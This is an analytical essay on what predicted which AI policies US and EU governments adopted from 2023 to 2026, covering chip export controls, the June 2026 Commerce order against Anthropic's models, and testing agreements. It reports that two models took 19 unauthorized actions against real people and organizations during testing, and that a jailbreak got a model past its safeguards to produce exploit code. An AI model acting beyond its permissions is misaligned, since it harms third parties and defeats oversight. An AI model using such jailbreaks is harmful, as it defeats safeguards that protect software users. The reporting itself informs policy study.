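# What predicts which AI policies governments adopt: security fit, industry acceptance, cost, or agreement among rival camps (2023–2026)

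## The dispute and its terms

Since 2023 the United States government, several US states and the European Union have considered many measures to control advanced artificial intelligence and adopted some of them. Researchers and advocates disagree about why some measures went ahead and others stalled. The US government restricted the sale of AI chips abroad and arranged to test companies' most capable models. It did not require a license to train or release a model, or cap the computing power a company may use in training. All four policies had supporters among people who worry about AI, so that support cannot fully explain which ones were adopted.

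President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Some administration officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. However, the section of the signed order that covers the framework does not authorize a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement for new models.

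A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training compute is the total number of computer operations used to train a model. An export control limits which foreign buyers may receive a product or technology, often by requiring a government license for the sale. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies; it needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Licensing means a legal requirement to get government permission before training or releasing a model, which is separate from an export license for chips. A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute.

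### The two accounts

People who disagree about how fast AI will advance, or how dangerous it will be, often want some of the same policies. A camp is a group of authors or organizations that share a view on those two questions. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argued for building AI policy on the overlaps between camps, through what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties agree on a measure without having to agree on the reasons for it. One might expect governments to adopt these shared policies first, since they start with more supporters and fewer opponents.

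According to the interest-based account, three other things predict adoption: whether a measure served a national-security goal the government already had, whether the affected companies would accept it, and what it cost. The strong form of the account is that once these three factors are known, agreement among rival camps adds nothing to the forecast. The weak form is only that the three factors predict adoption better than agreement does, so agreement could still tip a close decision. One clear counterexample would badly damage the strong form, but the weak form could survive several because it is a claim about the whole list of measures.

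According to the ideas-based account, intellectual convergence changed outcomes beyond what the three factors explain. At least some of the time, on this account, a government adopted a measure, or chose its form or date, because people with different views of AI had come to want the same thing. This could be true even if agreement alone is not enough to pass a law, and even if companies and security agencies also matter. Convergence could matter because it leaves a worked-out proposal ready when officials suddenly need one. It could also change what officials regard as a security problem or what companies will accept. These last two effects make the account hard to test, because they would appear in the record as security fit or industry acceptance.

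Ideas can also keep policies from being considered. Campbell (2002), reviewing research on ideas in politics, describes how paradigms that policymakers take for granted narrow the range of options they are likely to consider. He also finds that much of this literature does not make clear how one paradigm replaces another. That gap matters for AI because official views changed substantially in three years.

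### What counts as adoption

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats adoption as successful when a government selects one policy idea from competing alternatives and formally makes it public policy. This distinguishes adoption from reaching the agenda, which many proposals do without being adopted, and from implementation, where adopted policies can still fail. For AI, the definition needs to be a little stricter because governments have announced many measures that they did not carry out, so a measure counts as adopted only when a government puts it into effect.

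Adoption also has three levels, from lowest to highest: a voluntary arrangement, a binding rule, and a binding rule that survives. Executive Order 14409 binds federal agencies but only invites companies to take part, so its testing framework is voluntary for companies. Even voluntary adoption can be hard to observe. The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

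Survival is a separate level because governments sometimes reverse policies. A reversal means withdrawing, suspending, postponing or substantially weakening a measure already adopted. President Biden signed an order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's. A count of adopted policies would miss both the rescission and the return of similar tasks.

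### The four factors, and evidence from before the decision

Each factor is easy to find in hindsight. Officials who have adopted a measure will call it vital to security and affordable, and companies will often say they welcome it. Evidence for any of the factors therefore counts only if it dates from before the decision.

National-security fit is the extent to which a measure serves a security goal the government already holds and can be carried out with powers its security agencies already have. Both parts can be checked in documents, the goal in earlier strategy papers and the power in an existing statute. The chip rule of November 2026, which required no vote, is a clear example of the second part. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the rule without prior notice and comment, citing a 2018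 export-control law.

Industry acceptance is whether the affected companies supported a measure, tolerated it or fought it. It has to be recorded company by company, because "the industry" rarely has one position. Useful evidence includes consultation responses, lobbying disclosures and reports of what companies asked for while a text was still open. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed version allows up to 30. The limit moved toward what those officials wanted, but BGR doesn't say which companies wanted a shorter period. Three days after the signing, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said it would comply.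 That statement is weaker evidence of acceptance, because a company that had fought the order and lost might have said the same.

Cost means the burden a measure places on companies, the public budget, voters or trade, and how that burden is distributed. Budget estimates and the thresholds in a bill's text are the best early evidence of it. The 2026 order was designed to cost the government little. It relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to form. Visible costs carry more political weight than invisible benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about data-protection law, where companies lobby against the costs they see in their accounts and nobody lobbies for the benefits, because those don't show up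 in anyone's accounts.

The factor on the other side of the dispute is cross-camp consensus, meaning documented support for the same measure from camps that disagree about AI's speed or danger. Support from a single camp, however large, does not count as consensus, and neither does support for different measures described by the same word. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules for frontier models in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, including required technical testing. Someone who favors testing only if companies can decline it is also "for testing" but does not support the same policy.

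### Stigler: rules that serve the regulated

The interest-based account has a long history in economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it lives under, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because an industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracts. Producers tend to win because a compact group with a lot at stake will organize, while consumers, who each lose a little, will not. Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

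Stigler tested the theory on trucks. In the early 1930s every US state limited their weight, and the railroads, which were losing freight to them, wanted the limits tight. He modeled each state's limit as

limit = a + b × (farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a high-quality surface)

and used 1930 figures to explain the limits of 1932–33. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads could take the weight. The three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The design carries over to AI better than the theory does: measure the interests first, then see whether they predict the rule. The statistics don't carry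 over, because Stigler had 48 states with comparable limits and AI policy offers a short list of dissimilar measures.

Another of Stigler's examples bears on security fit. The US government limited oil imports in the name of national defense, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. If defense had been the real aim, he argued, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the Treasury would have kept the money that the quotas gave to refiners. A security justification can therefore hide a benefit to industry, and one way to check is to ask whether the government chose the policy instrument that best serves its stated goal.

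Stigler's general hypothesis is that any industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. Licensing is close to a textbook case of entry control, and in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI didn't get what it asked for. A defender of the interest-based account can reply that one company is not an industry, which is another reason to record acceptance company by company.

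The groups that benefit from a rule are also not always the ones that obtained it. The EU drafted its General Data Protection Regulation to protect rights, yet research collected in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that it cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. This fits Stigler's prediction about the effects of regulation, but it doesn't show that large firms wrote the law. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight with less certainty. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his view that rules can improve health or safety and still favor big companies, because big companies handle the paperwork more easily.

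### Wilson: who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory much too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or are spread across many, and matched each combination with a kind of politics. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) sets out the four types. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

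| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (rivers and harbors projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety measures against catastrophic harms such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and also passed a threshold of computing power. Only a handful of companies spend that much, so the costs would have been concentrated on them. The benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would have gone to everybody in amounts nobody could see. That puts the bill in the entrepreneurial cell, where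 a measure needs a determined sponsor to speak for an unorganized public. Its sponsor was State Senator Scott Wiener. A piece in The Guardian cites a poll in which at least 80 percent of California voters supported the bill's core provisions, and another, which also tested opponents' arguments, in which 62 percent were in favor. Groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run the surveys, and opponents dismissed them as biased. Even if the polls were accurate, Wilson's grid predicts that unorganized support will struggle against a few companies with a great deal to lose.

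The example also shows a weakness in the scheme, which is that people can disagree about which cell a bill belongs in. Opponents said the bill would hurt start-ups and anyone who builds on openly released models. If they were right, the costs would fall on a great many people rather than a few companies, and the bill would belong in another cell. DeLong reports the same objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often no one knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit.

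The grid also can't explain the opening puzzle on its own. Chip export controls fall in much the same cell as SB 1047, since a few chipmakers lose sales and the whole country is supposed to be safer. Yet the US government adopted the controls, while California's governor vetoed the bill. The interest-based account needs national-security fit to explain the difference, particularly the Commerce Department's existing authority to act.

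Wilson would not have accepted the strong form. DeLong reports that Wilson considered a single explanation of regulatory politics about as useful as a single explanation of disease, and that the book repeatedly stresses the importance of ideas, including whatever an agency's executives had learned in college years before. DeLong adds that capture theory, once people believed it, had a large effect on the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s, which fits the ideas-based account.

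### Kingdon: the short window

The ideas-based account draws on John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three streams that mostly develop separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organized groups. When the three meet, a window opens and a proposal can advance. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them.

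A crisis rarely leaves officials time to invent a policy, so they choose from existing proposals, and agreement between rival camps could determine which proposals are available. Signé reports that later work on Kingdon's framework also includes acceptable budgetary costs and limited organized opposition among the conditions for success. These are close to cost and industry acceptance. Later scholars have also split the policy window in two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and one for getting a decision, with veto powers and party numbers mattering more in the second. An idea might therefore have most of its influence at the agenda stage and still be rejected at the decision stage.

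Both accounts can explain the November 2026 chip rule. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and linked it to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as head of the chipmaker Nvidia days before. Kingdon's account explains the date fairly well, because a proposal was already waiting when a policy window opened. National-security fit explains why there was an agency able to use that window. Neither explanation requires agreement among rival camps.

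### Callander: the race against a growing industry

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) adds timing to the interest-based account. Policymakers mostly learn what harm a technology does by watching people use it, so they have reason to wait. While they wait, the industry grows and becomes an interest group. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules or shape them in its favor. Its political strength depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has and where its voters live. Market size helps with these but doesn't guarantee them.

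If Callander is right, a rule that was feasible in 2023 should have been harder to pass in 2026. He argues for this in his chapter but doesn't measure it, and his one example of the danger is the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. He also allows for the opposite outcome, because a politically divided industry may lack the strength to overwhelm policymakers, and its members may reveal useful information as they lobby against each other. Amodei describes Anthropic's support for state transparency laws, which suggests that AI companies don't always take the same position.

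### What would count against each account

The strong interest-based account would fail if a government adopted a binding rule that served no existing security goal, the main companies opposed it, it cost them a lot, and it survived anyway. If rival camps had backed the rule beforehand, the case would also support the ideas-based account. So would a pair of measures with similar security fit, industry acceptance and cost, if only the one with cross-camp support was adopted. The weak form is harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that, across all the measures including those that failed, consensus distinguished the adopted ones from the rest better than the three factors did.

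The ideas-based account would be weakened if measures consistently passed when the three factors favored them and failed when the factors were against them, regardless of cross-camp support. If the camps converged only after a government had acted, their agreement can't have caused the action. If they converged earlier, there should be some trace of their agreement in drafts, hearings or the careers of the people who wrote the rule.

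Most measures can't show which account is right, because the factors usually occur together. A cheap, voluntary measure that helps the security agencies is easy for every camp to endorse and for companies to accept, so both accounts predict its adoption. The informative measures are discriminating cases, meaning those for which the two accounts predict different outcomes. The failures of licensing and compute caps may not be discriminating cases. If only the most worried camp wanted these measures, the ideas-based account did not predict that governments would adopt them either.

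A bill to ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies unveiled in September 2026, could test the strong interest-based account. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how developers would need a federal permit to work on advanced AI under the bill. It was still a bill in November. If Congress passed it over the objections of the companies that would need the permits, and the law lasted, the strong interest-based account would be very hard to defend.

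## National-security fit: chip export controls and orders on AI models

The U.S. government could restrict AI chip exports without an act of Congress, but it would need one to require a federal permit for AI developers. Most of the case for national-security fit as a predictor of adoption depends on this difference.

By 2022 the US government had long treated China's military modernization as a threat, so officials did not need to be persuaded that the most advanced chips mattered. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the president already regulated exports of sensitive items and some activities of US persons anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work, and it already has the lists, licensing staff and penalties that a new AI regulator would have to create. The direct costs of export controls fall on a few exporters rather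 than on voters.

The export-control statute gives companies few places to fight controls, although on Wilson's grid concentrated costs should lead the few companies with a lot to lose to organize against them. According to the U.S. Code, export-control functions are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies publish a draft rule, take comments and defend the result in court. The president has to notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations, but Congress doesn't vote. The export-control statute's statement of policy in the U.S. Code permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", but the executive branch is responsible for that consideration.

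BIS can issue a public rule or put a foreign organization on its Entity List, so that anyone selling to it needs a license. It can also send a single company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a license. In June 2026 Commerce used one of these letters on an AI model. Just Security notes that it had used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

### Four rounds of chip controls

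The first round of controls began in late August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk of military use or diversion, and that the requirement could affect about $400 million of sales that quarter.

A public rule followed on October 7. Exporters now needed a license to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, or parts for its supercomputers. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories making advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial if the factory was Chinese-owned. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS said China used these products to build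 weapons, speed up military decisions, develop autonomous military systems and commit human rights abuses. None of these reasons concerns people losing control of AI, the most worried camp's fear. Researchers may still have influenced the rule's design, but the government could act without sharing their worries.

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) took public comments only after publishing the rule in the Federal Register on October 13, when parts of it had already been in force for six days. It received 49 comments. Nvidia said it did not expect the rule to have a material effect on its business, and soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with connections between chips slow enough to fall below the new threshold.

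BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It stopped using connection speed as a test and set limits on a chip's total processing performance and on its performance relative to its area, which covered the A800 and the newer H800. It also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries to make resale to China harder. The stated aim was still to keep China from using AI for military purposes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the Financial Times in May that a chip war with China risked enormous damage to American technology companies. But when the rule came out, the company said it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong.

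The rules of December 2, 2024 covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. BIS also added 140 organizations to the Entity List. BIS said it wanted to slow China's ability to make its own advanced chips for weapons and AI. Nvidia makes neither memory nor chipmaking equipment, so we can learn little from this round about what Nvidia would accept.

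The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 exempt allies, about 120 countries with capped imports, and a bar on adversaries such as China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The bureau again cited national security and foreign policy. This time Nvidia opposed the rule publicly. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and warned that it would weaken American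 leadership.

Nvidia went from tolerating the controls to attacking them, but BIS still issued all four rounds. This is good evidence that security fit can outweigh industry opposition when a government decides whether to adopt a measure. The same may not be true when it decides whether to keep one in force. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule most loudly, and the rule also had the weakest security fit, since most of the countries it capped were not U.S. rivals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements that were due to start on May 15, 2025.

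A measure can fit a security goal well enough for a government to adopt it without doing much to achieve that goal, so the adoption of chip controls doesn't show that they worked. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that China's gap with the United States narrowed during three years of restrictions. They point to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. However, customers may choose these models because they are cheap, and the figures can't show how strong Chinese models would be without the controls.

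### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. Accounts differ on whether the government supported the release. In a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Axios reported that officials had tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model, according to 9to5Mac.

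The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

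Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion, according to the copy Reuters saw. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in further tests, every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had already signed an open letter supporting its position.

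Commerce reversed the order in two steps. In a letter dated June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners access to Mythos 5. The letter covered organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 remained under the order until a second letter, dated June 30, withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

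According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

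Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to expand government access to some models before release and to provide computing power for government testing. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One source told Axios for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that such a scale might have prevented the episode. Axios also noted that Biden's 2023 order had required companies to share safety test results, including whether users could trick their models past the safeguards, and that Trump had scrapped the requirement.

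A less flattering explanation for the order is the government's existing dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Dario Amodei's hands-off role in the talks helped reduce friction. If the worry was Chinese and Russian military intelligence, it is also hard to see why the order covered British hospitals or Anthropic's own engineers. Such poor targeting is a reason to look for another motive, as in Stigler's check from the oil quotas.

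Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this, because no assessment has been published. Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review, because such letters don't require it. Within two weeks of the order, officials also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House. This is the best evidence that the feud wasn't the only reason for the order.

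### GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on June 25 and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. A preview of the model began the next day with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

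OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI judged that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The model had found bugs in two web browsers' code but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it had accepted the limits as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

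CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, then ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced a public release for July 9. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

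### Was this licensing without a licensing law?

Two critics cited in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) saw this as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Neither episode is quite licensing in the strict sense.

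| | Licensing law | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal duty** | Yes | Yes, for access by foreign nationals | No, according to the White House |
| **Timing** | Before training or release | Three days after release | Before release |
| **Who it covers** | Every developer above a threshold | One company, two models | One company, one model family |
| **Published criteria** | Normally | None | None |
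| **Outcome** | Permission granted or refused | Withdrawn after 18 days | Public launch after about two weeks |

OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's most capable models were still under restriction, so it had just seen what the government could do to a company. Kessler made the connection explicit at the hearing when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. A request backed by that kind of threat is not fully voluntary, but it falls short of a licensing system, which would apply to everyone who meets its criteria. The government had shown only that it could stop particular models when it chose to. Trump's order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licensing under its testing framework but left BIS's older powers in place.

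Those powers may not extend this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. A deeper problem is that using the model may not count as an "export". Under the regulations, a "deemed export" to a foreigner inside the United States requires someone to release controlled technology or its source code. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

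The government's best reply is probably that access to a model could leak some of the underlying technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, and deemed-export rules still exclude finished programs. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

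This matters for the interest-based account because the second half of security fit is a power the agency already has. In June 2026, a plausible claim to such a power was enough for Commerce. An agency that acts by private letter, with little exposure to ordinary court review, can get a company to comply long before anyone settles whether the law allows the demand.

### The race with China

National security is also one of the main arguments against regulating AI. Opponents of regulation argue that American leadership in AI is itself a security goal, and that safety rules would give China the lead because they slow American developers and China won't slow down in return. OpenAI used a milder version against SB 1047 in August 2024, when it wrote to Senator Wiener that AI's importance for national security and competitiveness called for federal rather than state rules on frontier models. At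 the July hearing, Kessler said more generally that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Graylin and Rosenwasser grant that heavy-handed rules can slow a fast-moving field and protect the companies already in it. Their main objection is that China does regulate AI, with rules on recommendation algorithms introduced in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Developers must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer a model to the public, and more than 700 large models had completed that process by the end of 2025. They add that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the domestic ones, in order to build up Chinese chipmakers. A country that put the AI race above everything else would presumably have let its companies buy the better chips.

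I think a defender of the race argument still has a decent answer.

China's review is evidence against the premise that China imposes nothing on its own companies before release. But much of the review concerns political content, so it doesn't show how much a demanding test for dangerous capabilities would slow a developer down.

If security can justify both restricting AI and leaving it alone, it could explain any outcome. Security fit is therefore useful only if it predicts which measures the security argument will help. The obvious prediction is that governments will adopt restrictions that fall on foreigners and avoid those that slow their own companies. The chip controls and the failure of federal licensing both fit that prediction.

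The events of June 2026 fit less well. The order to Anthropic formally applied only to foreigners, but it took the models away from American customers too, and the request to OpenAI limited American customers directly. The government had a second security goal, keeping strong hacking tools away from attackers, and for a few weeks that goal took priority over speed. Supporters of the race argument soon had a new example. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to American policy, but a company can't train a model in a day, so the order affected at most the timing and marketing.

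### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Someone who scored the October 2022 chip rule for "security fit" on October 6 would have found both a declared goal and a usable power, so in this case the term is not just a label for whatever the government ended up doing. The statute was four years old. The head of BIS had told Congress in July that he was reviewing controls on China, and Nvidia had disclosed its letter by the start of September. On September 16, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, previewed the new approach in a speech, as Covington (2022) noted.

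The order would have been harder to predict on June 11, 2026. The goal was visible, because Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was too good at finding vulnerabilities to release widely, and officials were already building a testing framework. BIS also had a history of sending private letters about chips. But the administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule, which contained the only explicit control on model weights, and nine days earlier the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing. A careful forecaster would probably have scored the goal high and the power low, and so failed to predict the order.

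People can also create security fit on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, presented AI policy, including tighter control of AI chips, in terms of deterrence and nonproliferation. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a month earlier. If such efforts changed what officials considered a threat, the ideas-based account partly explains later security measures. Anthropic's warning about Mythos is a more direct example, because officials later acted against the company over the kind of danger it had described. But that warning came from one developer, not from an agreement between rival camps. The second half of the definition is also harder to create than the first, because new language can't give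 an agency a statute to act under.

Security fit has sometimes failed to predict what the government did. In October 2025, four committee chairmen in Congress sent BIS a letter identifying high-risk sectors for action, including chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. In July 2026, a congressman was still asking Kessler why the agency had not acted. S&P Global reports that BIS had added no organization to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by CSIS's count. The rival was the same and BIS had the power to act, so security fit alone would have predicted more activity. The United States and China had agreed on a trade truce in autumn 2025, so the cost to trade is a likely reason for the restraint.

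## Industry acceptance: testing agreements and voluntary commitments

The US government can stop a chip shipment without the seller's consent, but it has relied on AI developers to give it access to unreleased models for testing. A testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement that gives a government body this access so it can evaluate a model's risks. By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had each signed one with the US government.

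Industry acceptance should predict testing agreements and voluntary commitments better than it predicts other AI policies, because companies can decline to join. But signed agreements are weak evidence for this, since companies accept the voluntary deals they join almost by definition. Better evidence comes from what governments gave up to get companies to join, and from a few weeks in 2026 when the companies wanted different things.

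### Why a developer would agree to a test

When a government tests a model, the developer's staff have to prepare it and answer questions, the release may slip, and outsiders examine a product that rivals would like to see. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to weigh the intellectual property and competitive implications before they take part in the federal review.

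In return, a developer gets help that it can't easily buy. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon depends partly on classified knowledge, which most of a company's engineers aren't allowed to see. Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem in 2024. A developer can also tell customers and legislators that someone with no stake in its sales has examined the model.

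Developers also get some confidentiality. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that Trump's June 2026 order requires nondisclosure, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections for submitted models, and safeguards against leaks by insiders. These protections can let a developer learn about a weakness in its model without its competitors getting the details. But testers still publish some of their findings. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorized actions that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests.

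The testers can't stop a release. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company, which decides what to do. Commerce's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 relied on export-control law, not on a testing agreement. Still, the order suggests one reason a developer might hesitate to accept voluntary testing, which is that another agency with stronger powers might use what the testers learn.

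### From eight promises to a testing center

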